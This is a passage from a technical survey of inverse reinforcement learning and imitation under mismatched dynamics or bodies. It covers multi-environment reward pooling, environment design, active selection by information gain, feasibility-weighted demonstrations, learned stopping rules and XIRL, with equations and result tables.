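where $\theta_2$ is the angle and $C$ depends on the problem. $C$ can be extremely small. With four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the published formula for $1/C$ contains a factor of about 17 million, so the theorem helps to compare pairs of environments but not to work out how much data to collect. In a test on a windy grid, with one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind, a stronger wind gave a larger angle and a reward that transferred better.

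### One reward, one policy per environment

The algorithms that pool recordings look for the one reward that makes all of them most probable, each under its own dynamics:

$$\max_r\ \sum_i\ \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi(a\mid s;\,r,\,T_i)$$

$D_i$ contains the demonstrations from environment $i$, and $\pi(\cdot\mid s;r,T_i)$ is the soft-optimal policy there. In each round, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's version trains one policy per environment on the current reward. It then compares each policy's occupancy with that of the expert in the same environment, adds up the differences and adjusts the reward.

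This method removes the main difficulty of learning under a mismatch, because no policy has to match an expert who acted under other dynamics. It therefore does no harm if a demonstrator can do things the learner cannot. The learner's own environment does not have to be among those recorded, since the learner trains a new policy under $T^L$ once the reward has been learned. However, the method needs a model or simulator of every demonstration environment.

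The algorithms need to be told which environment each demonstration came from, since imitating the mixture can produce behaviour that no expert showed, such as braking before a bend only half the time. Ovinnikov and colleagues describe a related problem for adversarial methods, in which a discriminator that labels all demonstrations as "expert" learns to count states that happen to be common in the pooled data as part of the goal.

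Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt AIRL to several environments. Each one gets its own policy and its own discriminator, built around

$$f_i(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h_i(s')-h_i(s)$$

All discriminators share the reward $g$, which depends only on the state. The expert's value function changes with the dynamics, so each environment needs its own shaping term $h_i$. The algorithm, AIRL-ME, returns $g$.

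### Choosing the next environment

Expert time is usually scarce, so it matters which environments the expert demonstrates in. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a learner could measure rewards if it could build any environment. To find the state with the highest reward, the learner pairs the states up and lets the expert either stay in a state or move to its partner, which halves the candidates with every environment. It finds the state with the lowest reward in the same way. In every other state, the expert then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The learner changes the odds of the gamble until the expert's choice flips, which shows where the state's reward lies between the lowest and the highest. Since one environment can test many states at once, about 21 environments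 would measure 100 states to within a hundredth of the reward range.

Real experimenters can't change the dynamics that freely. They can move walls or add weight, so Amin and Singh also studied a learner that picks from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment that would rule out the most candidate rewards if the expert gave the least informative response. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes where one cell had a reward of 10, five cells had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Without repeated experiments, even the best single maze and settings left an error above 5 in some cell. Amin and Singh assume an exactly optimal expert, and their rule has to search over all remaining rewards, which they could only approximate by sampling.

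#### Environment design

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by how badly the learner would currently do in them. Let the learner hold a belief over rewards $R$, and let $V^\pi_{R,T}$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ and dynamics $T$. The next environment is the solution of

$$\max_{T}\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\big]$$

The term in brackets is the regret, the return that $\pi$ loses compared with the best policy for $R$. Returns are linear in the reward, so the policy that minimizes the average regret is optimal for the average reward. If the maximum is zero, the average reward gives an optimal policy in every environment on the list.

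In the swapped-actions example, suppose the learner has seen only the normal environment and thinks two rewards equally likely: $u=0.9,\ w=0$ (the expert likes action $a$) and $u=0,\ w=0.9$ (the expert likes $x$). In both the normal and merged environments, $a$ is optimal under either reward, so the regret is 0. In the swapped environment, one reward favours $a$ and the other $b$. Either choice loses 0.9 half the time, so the regret is 0.45. Under the rule, the expert therefore goes to the swapped environment, which resolves the ambiguity.

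In small problems, the algorithm ED-BIRL samples from the Bayesian posterior over rewards. AIRL provides no posterior, so ED-AIRL, the version for larger problems, runs AIRL separately on each environment's recordings and uses the resulting rewards as candidates. It then searches for the environment where the best policy for AIRL-ME's joint reward falls furthest short of optimal under those candidates.

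The first test was a maze with three goals and strips of lava, where the learner could place obstacles before each round. The learner saw two trajectories per maze. After three rounds, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and all the lava strips. Learning from a fixed maze failed because the expert always walks to the nearest goal. Learning from randomly generated mazes, some of which had no route to any goal, also failed.

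#### Does the choice of environment help on robots?

The robot experiments test the learned reward itself, which few studies of dynamics mismatch do. For each task, Kleine Buening and colleagues made 20 demonstration environments and 10 separate test environments by moving walls or by changing gravity and the robot's body. They used 50 trajectories for every method. For ED-AIRL, DR-AIRL (AIRL-ME with randomly chosen environments) and RIME, the robust imitation method of Chae and colleagues, the trajectories came from five environments, or ten in the maze. For AIRL, GAIL and cloning, all 50 came from the unmodified environment. For the three AIRL methods, the researchers trained a new policy on the learned reward in each test environment. The table gives scores in the test environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

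| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| DR-AIRL | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | −95 |
| AIRL | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | −97 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 | −45 |
| GAIL | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 | 75 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |

(The paper's main table gives cloning −6 on Hopper, which repeats GAIL's score on Half-Cheetah. The 27 here comes from the appendix.)

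Recording demonstrations in several environments clearly helped on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, where even choosing the environments at random beat AIRL by more than 20 points. There is weaker evidence for choosing them deliberately. ED-AIRL beat random selection in the maze and on Swimmer, but scored slightly below it on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. With standard errors of up to 13 points, only the gain in the maze looks reasonably reliable.

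RIME matched the reward-learning methods on Hopper and failed elsewhere. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that their environments differ more from one another than those in RIME's own study. The comparison also favours the AIRL methods, because RIME has to use one policy everywhere while they train a new one in each test environment. Retraining is a fair way to test a reward, but it assumes that the learner can practise in the test environment.

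On Swimmer, the original actions kept working under the new physics, and behavioral cloning beat every other method. On Ant, the three AIRL methods did worse than acting at random. AIRL is known to struggle with the standard Ant, and the researchers wanted to see whether using several environments would help.

In the maze, AIRL barely improved with extra trajectories from a single environment, while ED-AIRL kept improving until it had about 25 trajectories, when its performance levelled off at around 65. A plot of AIRL's learned reward explains its lack of improvement, since it rewards only collecting the targets from right to left, as the expert had. If the right-hand target were blocked, this reward would penalize the agent for collecting the others.

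ED-AIRL takes a lot of compute. The number of policies it trains grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds on one robot took half a day to a full day on one machine.

### Active selection by information gain

Villin and colleagues (November 2026) look for a rule that needs less computation and has a guarantee. In each of $n$ rounds, their learner picks one of a fixed list of dynamics and receives $m$ expert trajectories from it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$.

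The rule rests on how sensitive the soft-optimal policy is to the weights. If a small change in some direction of $\theta$ would visibly change the expert's behaviour under dynamics $T$, then recordings from $T$ say a lot about that direction. The second derivative of the optimal value measures this:

$$I_T(\theta)=\nabla^2_\theta V^*_T(\theta)$$

The matrix is zero along directions that demonstrations under $T$ can never reveal, such as potential shaping. Adding the matrices of all past rounds gives the information collected so far, $G_k$. The gain from another visit to $T$ is

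$$g_k(T)=\big\|\,G_k^{-1/2}\,I_T\,G_k^{-1/2}\big\|$$

which is large when $T$ informs directions about which $G_k$ holds little. (The inverse covers only directions that some environment on the list can reveal.) In the example, the normal environment informs only $u+w$. At the estimate $u=w=0.45$, the swapped environment carries about four times as much information about the missing direction as the merged one does, so this rule also picks the swapped environment.

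The matrices depend on the weights the learner wants to find. The algorithm therefore starts by cycling through the list of environments, and picks the one with the largest gain only once the estimate is reliable. This adds little computation, because the algorithm builds the matrices from policies that IRL has to compute anyway.

#### The guarantee

After the warm-up, Villin and colleagues bound the return that the learned reward loses in any environment on the list, up to logarithmic factors, by a multiple of

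$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{n\,m}$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the list can reveal, and $d_*$ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the formula does not include the length of the list. If the learner simply cycles through the list, their analysis replaces $d_U$ with the number of environments, because the learner keeps returning to environments that reveal nothing new about the reward.

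For an environment that is not on the list, a second term appears that more data cannot remove. It measures how much the best policy in that environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. If the list held only the normal environment, the merged environment would have this bias, and correcting it would require a more varied list.

With the episode length and temperature that Villin and colleagues used, the guarantee's warm-up condition would take about a billion rounds to satisfy, even on favourable assumptions, and their budget was 100. They instead treat the warm-up length as a setting and make it a third of the budget. The bound is also better for active selection only when the list of environments is longer than $d_U$. Their first experiments had 10 environments and 100 reward weights, so the theory predicts little or no gain from active selection there.

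#### What the experiments found

Villin and colleagues compared their method with six baselines over 20 random seeds: environment design, cycling through the list of environments, IRL from a single environment, GAIL from a single environment, behavioral cloning, and RIME. The first problems were random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. They built each list of 10 dynamics with chosen principal angles, which controlled how much the environments differed. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well. As the environments diverged, the methods that used a single environment stopped improving.

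The table gives the loss after 100 trajectories, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 environments that were not on the list. In a "uniform" list, all pairs of environments differ by a similar amount. In an "uneven" list, some environments are much more isolated than others.

| Method | Uniform list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
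| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Active selection adds little when the list of environments is uniform, where nearly all the benefit comes from having several environments. When the list is uneven, it cuts the loss by about a third compared with cycling through the environments. It concentrates on environments that resemble many others and on the most isolated one.

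The second task had 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100, hence the headline figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The version with the warm-up, the one the theorem covers, caught up after about 60. On the random MDPs too, the final loss rose steadily with the length of the warm-up, although a warm-up of a third of the budget raised it by only about 15 percent. Skipping the warm-up seems better in practice, at least in small problems where the learner can compute every policy exactly.

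Villin and colleagues also tried choosing the whole sequence in advance, for cases where the expert is available only once. On the random MDPs this stayed competitive, but in the mazes it did worse than cycling.

About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and active selection often picked them. A soft-optimal expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the cells the expert can reach are worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard such mazes as useless, and their rule avoids them because every policy does equally well there. Whether these mazes are useful depends on the demonstrator. A person in a maze with no reachable goal would probably stop walking or complain, and a learner that treated this as a soft-optimal response would draw the wrong conclusion.

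### What pooling assumes

The swapped-actions example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose the log-odds are 0.9 in the normal environment and −0.45 in the swapped one. Solving the equations gives $u=0.225$ and $w=0.675$, a mild liking for action $a$. But an expert with $u=0$ could produce the same numbers in at least three ways:

- The demonstrator in the swapped environment cares half as much about $x$, so the two do not share a reward.
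- The demonstrator there is just as keen but twice as erratic, so the *temperature*, the amount of randomness in its choices, differs.
- The swapped actions work less reliably than the learner thinks, so the learner has the wrong dynamics.

A temperature that is wrong by the same factor in every environment does little harm. Villin and colleagues note that it only rescales the learned reward, which here would multiply $u$ and $w$ by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. The harm comes from randomness that varies between environments, which is likely when some are harder to handle than others.

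*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a shared reward by giving each of many tasks its own reward, which is assumed to be a combination of a few basis functions common to all tasks. But the demonstrations for every task come from the same environment, so the method pools demonstrations from different tasks but not from different dynamics. The user must also specify the dynamics of the environment where the rewards will be reused.

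Errors in the estimated dynamics matter most when the environments barely satisfy the rank condition, because a small error can make a matrix that fails the condition appear to satisfy it. According to Rolland and colleagues, if every estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the test is trustworthy only if the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix exceeds $\epsilon\gamma\sqrt{2m}$, where $m$ is the number of actions.

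The expert has to know the dynamics as well. Someone who has not noticed that the actions are swapped keeps choosing $a$ with log-odds of 0.9, and the learner infers that this person simply likes action $a$. Each new environment therefore needs an expert who has had time to adapt to it, which adds to the effort that active selection is meant to reduce. None of these studies measured this added effort. Their experts were policies computed for each environment, which need no time to adapt beyond the computation.

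The remaining requirement is that someone can change the environment. This is realistic in a driving simulator or in a robotics lab, where adding weight to an object costs less than another hour of a skilled operator's time. Rolland and colleagues point out that in economics the environment often changes by itself, so observing a single agent for long enough can replace observing several experts.

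When only one environment is available and the learner's dynamics are known, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a partial substitute for pooling. The usual procedure estimates a reward from the recordings and then plans with it under $T^L$, so errors in the reward carry over to the plan. The paper instead solves the equations of both environments together, which removes the first-order effect of errors in the demonstration environment's equations. This method outperformed the usual procedure in a simulator of sepsis treatment. However, the recordings have to cover the situations that matter under $T^L$. If they come only from the example's normal environment, they still cannot separate $u$ from $w$.

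## Leaving out what the learner cannot reproduce

Pooling requires a model of every environment in which someone demonstrated, but the learner often has only a mixed set of recordings. These come from agents that share its state description but have different abilities, such as stronger motors or extra joints. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints that puts a book on a shelf. In some recordings it lifts the book over the other books, and in others it swings the book around them. The learner's arm has only three working joints and can move only in a single plane, so it can copy the lift but not the swing. If it follows the swing as closely as it can, it may hit the other books.

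State matching would use all of these recordings and have the learner match them as closely as it can. The alternative is to score each recording by how well the learner could reproduce it and imitate mainly the high-scoring ones.

### Replaying demonstrations with an inverse dynamics model

A step from one state to another is feasible if some action of the learner produces it with nonzero probability. An exact inverse dynamics model, given the two states, would return that action, or "none" if there isn't one. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, decided against filtering on that answer, because it treats a near miss like a hopeless case and near misses are still useful. Their model always returns an action, and the score depends on where the actions lead:

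1. As in SAIL, a network learns the inverse dynamics from the learner's random movements, here in a simulator.
2. For each demonstration, the simulator starts the learner in the first recorded state. At every step the network receives the learner's current state and the demonstrator's next one, and the learner executes the action that the network returns.
3. The average distance between the two paths sets the weight, which is 1 below a threshold $d_{min}$, 0 above a threshold $d_{max}$, and falls in a straight line between them.

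Both thresholds come from replaying the learner's own random trajectories. The threshold $d_{min}$ is the smallest replay error, and $d_{max}$ is the largest error when the simulator also shifts each state by a small amount. The user chooses the size of the shift, and if it is too large, infeasible demonstrations get through.

A feasible demonstration can still be bad, so Cao and Sadigh multiply this weight by an optimality score. The score compares the demonstration's return with the best return among feasible demonstrations that start nearby. A version of GAIL that ignores actions then trains on transitions sampled in proportion to the combined weight.

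Their hardest tests used 1,000 demonstrations per task. One percent came from a good policy on the learner's own body. Half of the rest came from a barely trained policy on that body, and the other half from a good policy on a different one. The table gives returns:

| Learner | No weights | Feasibility only | Optimality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, back joint locked | 20 | 24 | 63 | 122 |
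| Swimmer, front joint locked | 12 | 0 | 150 | 167 |
| Ant, legs near the x-axis | −48 | −42 | 689 | 1,979 |
| Ant, legs near the y-axis | 1,152 | 1,621 | 1,389 | 1,709 |
| Real arm with 3 joints | −1,177 | −1,203 | −902 | −500 |

The feasibility score alone helped on only one task, which is unsurprising because the learner's body can reproduce everything the barely trained policy did on that same body. The score helps more when combined with the optimality score, most clearly on the first ant. But the optimality score requires the true return of every demonstration, which IRL users normally don't have.

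### The feasibility decision process

Cao, Hao and colleagues object that this score depends on an inverse dynamics model, which can be hard to learn. They train a policy to follow the demonstrations instead, and measure how far it falls behind. The policy acts in a *feasibility MDP*, which has the learner's states, actions and dynamics but a new reward, the negative distance to where the demonstrator was at the same time:

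$$r_t=-\big\|s_{t+1}-s^d_{t+1}\big\|$$

One could start the learner in each demonstrated state and score a single step, but it may have no way of getting to that state. Each attempt therefore starts from the beginning of a demonstration, on the assumption that all the agents share the same starting states. Cao and colleagues train one such policy for each demonstrator. A demonstration $\xi$ then gets the weight

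$$w(\xi)=\exp\left(\frac{-\sum_t\gamma_f^t\,\|s_t-s_t^d\|-C}{\sigma}\right)$$

$C$ is the highest total that any demonstration achieves, so the demonstration the learner follows best gets a weight of 1. The scale $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls for the others. The discount $\gamma_f$ is 0.9 because a learner that has left the path tends to drift further away, and without discounting, all infeasible demonstrations would look equally bad.

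The discount also makes late errors count for little. An error at step 50 counts for less than one percent of the same error at the start, so a demonstration that becomes impossible for the learner halfway through can keep nearly full weight. In addition, the policy receives the learner's state but not the demonstration it is supposed to follow. If two demonstrations pass through the same state and then diverge, the policy cannot follow both, and at least one gets a lower weight than it should.

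Each transition gets the weight of the demonstration it comes from. The learner then samples transitions by weight and imitates them with GAIfO. The scoring takes about 500,000 simulated steps, compared with 70 million for the imitation.

#### Results on simulated robots and an arm

Cao and colleagues gave each learner a few demonstrations from two demonstrators and many from two others, most of them with very different physics. The Walker's feet, for example, had a friction of 24.9. It received 50 demonstrations each from frictions of 19.9 and 9.9, and 500 each from 0.9 and 0.7. The Hopper lived under a gravity of 15, with 50 demonstrations each from gravities of 20 and 9.8 and 500 each from 5 and 2. The Swimmer's back joint could barely bend, and the Half-Cheetah's front leg had one percent of its normal force. The returns are averages over five runs:

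| Method | Swimmer | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL on all demonstrations | 31 | 261 | 2,444 | 3,010 |
| SAIL | −3 | 19 | −603 | −7 |
| Inverse dynamics score | 48 | 227 | 2,594 | 1,916 |
| Feasibility MDP | 74 | 3,144 | 2,831 | 3,330 |
| Demonstrators' own average | 106 | 3,098 | 3,229 | 3,460 |

The feasibility MDP had the highest return on all four robots. Its lead is very clear on Walker and fairly clear on Hopper, but could be chance on Swimmer and Half-Cheetah ($p=0.12$ and $0.19$ against the inverse dynamics score). SAIL, which follows the recorded states more strictly than GAIL, did worst because most of those states came from dynamics that differ from the learner's. Cao and colleagues chose the mixtures so that imitating every demonstration would fail. The results therefore show that filtering can make a bad data set usable, but not how often real data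 sets need it.

On the bookshelf task, 43 of the 48 demonstrations came from the seven-joint arm and 5 from the three-joint arm that was learning the task. The feasibility MDP had a higher success rate than every other method, both in simulation and on the real arm, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can't help when the demonstrator is weaker than the learner. The learner can reproduce everything such a demonstrator does, including its slowness, so all of it gets a high weight.

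### Scoring single steps, and asking for better demonstrations

In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) score each transition separately and need no simulator runs before training. During training, a network learns to compress and reconstruct the transitions the robot experiences. It is less accurate on transitions unlike any of these, so demonstrated transitions with large reconstruction errors get low weights in GAIfO's discriminator.

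They tested this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk to an object and pick it up. The 30 demonstrations came from people moving a hand-held device, sometimes faster or at steeper angles than the robot could manage. In simulation, the method succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials, depending on the object's position, and plain GAIfO succeeded in 35 to 42 percent. On the real robot, with ten trials per setting, the method succeeded in 70 to 80 percent and GAIfO in 10 to 20 percent.

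A robot's experience is an imperfect guide to its ability, because a movement it has not yet tried looks the same as one it cannot make. In a simpler test with a moving point, the average weight of demonstrations the learner could reproduce rose from 0.14 early in training to 0.92 by the end, while that of infeasible demonstrations rose from 0.02 to 0.14. A feasible step may keep a low weight for a long time if the learner has to discover it by itself. Takebayashi and colleagues add that the score ignores surroundings such as terrain and obstacles, which also determine what is possible.

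One can also ask a human demonstrator for a better demonstration. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) had 15 people demonstrate two tasks with a hand-held gripper. An inverse model estimated the robot's action for each step, a forward model predicted where that action would lead, and the step was scored by the gap between the prediction and the demonstration. The system showed people their scores in colour afterwards, made the handle vibrate during steps that scored poorly, or did both. Policies trained on demonstrations made without feedback never inserted a peg, while policies trained on demonstrations made with both kinds of feedback succeeded 90 percent of the time. For tracing a circle, the rates were 27 and 88 percent. Everyone demonstrated without feedback first, so practice may explain part of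 the gain.

The experiment also measured how much filtering helps once people have had feedback. With all of their recordings, the success rate for the peg was 90 percent with the filter and 88 percent without it, and for the circle it was 88 percent either way. With only the first half of the recordings, the filter raised the success rate from 32 to 76 percent for the peg and from 36 to 64 percent for the circle. Filtering thus helped most when there was little data and people were still learning what the robot could do.

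Researchers who train humanoid robots on human motion capture filter large collections of motions. *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (2024) trained one simulated policy to track 10,000 motions and kept the roughly 8,500 that the policy could follow. *EGM* (2025) removed motions that a trained policy tracked badly, which left 10,393, but used a smaller, hand-screened set because it gave better results. *LIMMT* (2026) argues that poor motions do their damage early in training by steering it in the wrong direction. *OmniTrack* (2026) instead repairs motions by generating physically consistent versions in simulation before training. It found that unrepaired motions hurt learning more as the data set grew.

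### When only infeasible demonstrations reach the goal

Filtering assumes that the remaining demonstrations still show the task. Cao and colleagues state this assumption, and their experiments satisfy it because every data set included successful demonstrations that the learner could come close to reproducing.

The walk along a line shows how a strict filter can fail. Suppose that, besides the expert who strides from cell 0 to 2 to 4 and stays there, a second demonstrator moves one cell at a time, like the learner, and paces between cells 0 and 1. An exact inverse dynamics model finds no learner action that produces either of the expert's strides. The filter therefore deletes the expert's recording, the only one that shows the goal, and the learner copies the pacing.

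With graded weights, the outcome depends on the setting $\sigma$. If the learner follows the strider as closely as it can, it is one cell behind after the first step, two after the second, one after the third and then level. With $\gamma_f=0.9$, the discounted total of these gaps is $0.9+1.62+0.73\approx3.25$, so the strider's weight is $e^{-3.25/\sigma}$, while the pacer's is 1. The strider's weight is 0.52 at $\sigma=5$ but only 0.04 at $\sigma=1$, and the recordings give no basis for choosing between these values. If the pacer's recording is missing, the strider becomes the demonstrator the learner can follow best, and its weight rises to 1. Adding a recording that looks harmless can therefore hide the goal.

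Cao and Sadigh's optimality score may not solve this, even though the strider earns a higher return, because it compares each demonstration only with feasible ones. If the strider's average replay error of 0.8 cells exceeds $d_{max}$, the strider is excluded and the pacer gets the full score as the best remaining demonstrator.

A reward learned from the filtered recordings would also contain nothing about cell 4. State matching would keep cell 4 as a target, but it would also keep the arm's swing around the books. The slow walker can reach every cell that the strider visited, though in more steps, while the three-joint arm can never reach the swinging arm's positions. A better filter would therefore drop unreachable states and keep those that take longer to reach.

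*To Follow or not to Follow* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduces SILO, which skips demonstration states that the learner cannot reach. One policy picks a sub-goal from the next five states of the demonstration, and a second policy takes as many actions as it needs to get there. The first policy earns a reward of 1 each time the second reaches a sub-goal. A failure ends the episode, so the first policy learns to skip states that the second cannot reach. A discount discourages it from skipping more than necessary. On the line, the learner would take two steps to reach each of the strider's cells.

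In one test of SILO, a robot had to push a block along a demonstrated path after an obstacle was added that blocked every demonstration. A filter on whole trajectories would have had no usable ones to keep. A robot that followed the demonstrated states one by one never succeeded, and one that picked randomly among the next five succeeded at most 23 percent of the time. SILO did far better than both. But it needs a reachable state among the next five, so a longer unreachable stretch would stop it. It also learns a policy but no reward.

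### Stopping when the recordings no longer help

The filters above determine before or during training what to ignore, and all of them let the learner practise. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a learner that can't practise and must decide while acting whether it still knows what to do. The learner has $m$ recordings of states and actions from the demonstration environment, and $n$ recordings of only the states the same expert visits in the test environment. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where good drivers go but not how they steer.

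The learner returns a policy $\pi$ and a rule for stopping at some time $\tau$. Goel and colleagues require that the learner rarely stop before the episode ends in the demonstration environment, and that its cost up to $\tau$ in the test environment be at most slightly higher than the expert's cost under the same stopping rule. The dynamics may change in any way between the two environments.

The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies and discards those that contradict any recorded action. It picks one of the survivors to act and a small group of others as validators. The learner stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. If every survivor were a validator, the learner would stop far too often, so the algorithm has to find a small group that still stops it in time.

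The algorithm plays a game on the state-only recordings. A challenger picks a surviving policy, and the algorithm picks $K$ validators. The challenger wins on a recording if its policy disagrees with the acting policy before any validator does. If the algorithm draws its validators from the same distribution as the challenger's policy, all $K+1$ draws are interchangeable, so the challenger's policy is strictly the first to disagree with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. With 19 validators, that is 5 percent. The expert is one of the surviving policies, so a validator usually disagrees with the acting policy before the learner departs from the expert.

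For deterministic policies, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ (leaving out a numerical error that extra computation can make as small as one likes):

$$P(\text{stop in demonstration environment})\le\frac{2Z}{m},\qquad \text{extra cost in test environment}\le C_{max}\Big(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\Big)$$

$$Z=\Big(\big\lceil\log_2\tfrac5\delta\big\rceil\big\lceil\tfrac2\eta\big\rceil+1\Big)\log|\Pi|+\log\tfrac5\delta$$

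$C_{max}$ is the highest possible cost of an episode, and the user chooses $\eta$, which sets the number of validators. The guarantee does not depend separately on the episode's length, whereas a test applied independently at every step would need a number of recordings that grows with the square of that length. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, which is far fewer than a neural network can represent. With $\delta=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, it still takes about 39,000 recordings of each kind to guarantee a stopping rate below 10 percent and an extra cost below 35 percent of $C_{max}$.

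The theorem does not limit how often the learner stops in the test environment. A learner that stopped there at the first step would meet the requirement, because it would have no cost. Goel and colleagues can limit how often the learner stops only if the dynamics change by a bounded amount. For stochastic policies, they replace the first disagreement with a running total of small differences, and the error then shrinks only with the fifth root of $m$. If the expert is not in $\Pi$, the error gains a term that grows with the square root of the best candidate's mismatch.

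An experiment tested the idea on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with 30 recordings of each kind and 20 repetitions. The demonstration environment had no wind, and the test environment had wind from one side and a stronger initial push. With a suitable threshold, the learner almost never stopped without wind and often stopped with it. When it stopped, the expert took over, and the total cost was lower than that of a cloned policy that never stopped. Some of this reduction came from the expert's flying. The experiment also replaced the validator game with a heuristic that picked three validators, so it did not test the algorithm that the theorem covers.

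The strongest condition is that the expert takes the same action in the same state in both environments. At the junction with reversed steering, the expert has to change its command from "left" to "right". All the recorded actions come from the environment with normal steering, so every surviving candidate commands "left", and no validator stops the learner before it reaches the dead end. Goel and colleagues also analyse experts that behave differently in the two environments, but their bound depends on some candidate policy agreeing with the expert in both. No candidate does so at the junction, so the bound allows any loss. The method can therefore handle changes that lead the expert into unfamiliar states, but not changes to the right action in a familiar state.

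## Learning a reward from demonstrators with a different body

The methods so far compare the learner's states with the expert's. That works for two ants with different legs, because the same list of joint angles describes both. No such list describes both a human hand and a two-fingered gripper, so their occupancies cannot match. Ma and colleagues used a moving point to demonstrate a maze for an ant, and avoided the problem by comparing only horizontal position. In most tasks it is harder to identify which part of the state the two bodies share.

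The two bodies may also solve the task differently. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person would probably scoop up all five at once, while a gripper might have to carry them one by one. Both end with five pens in the cup, but the states in between have little in common.

### Progress as a common measure

XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning) learns from videos of several different bodies succeeding at the same task. It learns to estimate how far along the task each frame is, then rewards the learner for getting further. The videos include no record of the actions taken, and nobody has to mark which frames correspond across videos.

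An encoder network $\phi$ turns each frame into a list of 32 numbers, its embedding. The training method, temporal cycle-consistency, tests whether a frame can find its way back to itself through another video:

1. Take frame $t$ of video $i$, with embedding $V_i^t$, and average the embeddings in video $j$, giving more weight to closer ones: $\tilde V=\sum_k\alpha_k V_j^k$ with $\alpha_k\propto e^{-\|V_i^t-V_j^k\|^2}$.
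2. Return to video $i$ and compute the average frame number near $\tilde V$: $\mu=\sum_k\beta_k\,k$ with $\beta_k\propto e^{-\|\tilde V-V_i^k\|^2}$.
3. Adjust the encoder to reduce $(\mu-t)^2$.

In the walk along a line, the walker's video shows cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the strider's shows cells 0, 2 and 4. Suppose the embedding is the cell number. The walker's frame 1 is equally close to the strider's cells 0 and 2, their average is 1, and the return trip lands at frame 1.02. The loss for that frame is almost zero, although the strider never stood in cell 1. An encoder that gave every frame the same embedding would always land on the middle frame, and its average loss on the walker's video would be 2.

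After training, XIRL freezes the encoder and averages the embeddings of all the final frames into a goal embedding $g$. The reward is

$$r(s)=-\frac1\kappa\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance from the first frames to the goal. On the line, $g=4$ and $\kappa=4$, so cells 0 to 4 pay −4, −2.25, −1, −0.25 and 0. A learner that moves one cell at a time earns more with every step. Under a mismatch, MCE IRL would have penalized it for crossing cells 1 and 3.

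The cycle test does not guarantee this ordering. Suppose all the videos pass through the same five stages, and the encoder places every stage equally far from every other. Each frame then cycles back to itself, but the reward is the same at every stage until the last. Zakka and colleagues show experimentally, but do not prove, that distance to the goal tracks progress. A plausible reason is that neighbouring frames look alike and so get similar embeddings.

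### Holding out a body

Zakka and colleagues built a benchmark, X-MAGICAL, in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. The true reward is the fraction of blocks in the zone at the end. The agent's body is a long, medium or short stick, or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up all the blocks at once and needed 48 time steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. The benchmark includes 1,000 demonstrations from each body.

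In the main test, the encoder learned from three bodies, and the fourth then trained on the frozen reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated this with each body held out in turn. Plots averaged over five runs show that the new body learned much faster with XIRL's reward than with three other learned rewards, one of which was a classifier that recognizes final frames. In some cases it also improved faster than with the true reward.

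This tests the learned reward directly, but the four versions of the test are not equally hard. Three of the bodies are sticks that differ only in length, and the medium stick falls between the other two. Only the version that holds out the gripper tests the reward on a new shape.

The researchers also trained an encoder on videos of people pushing an object, then used the reward from that encoder to teach a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with the environment's reward alone. They did not train a policy for a physical robot.

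### Objects instead of pixels

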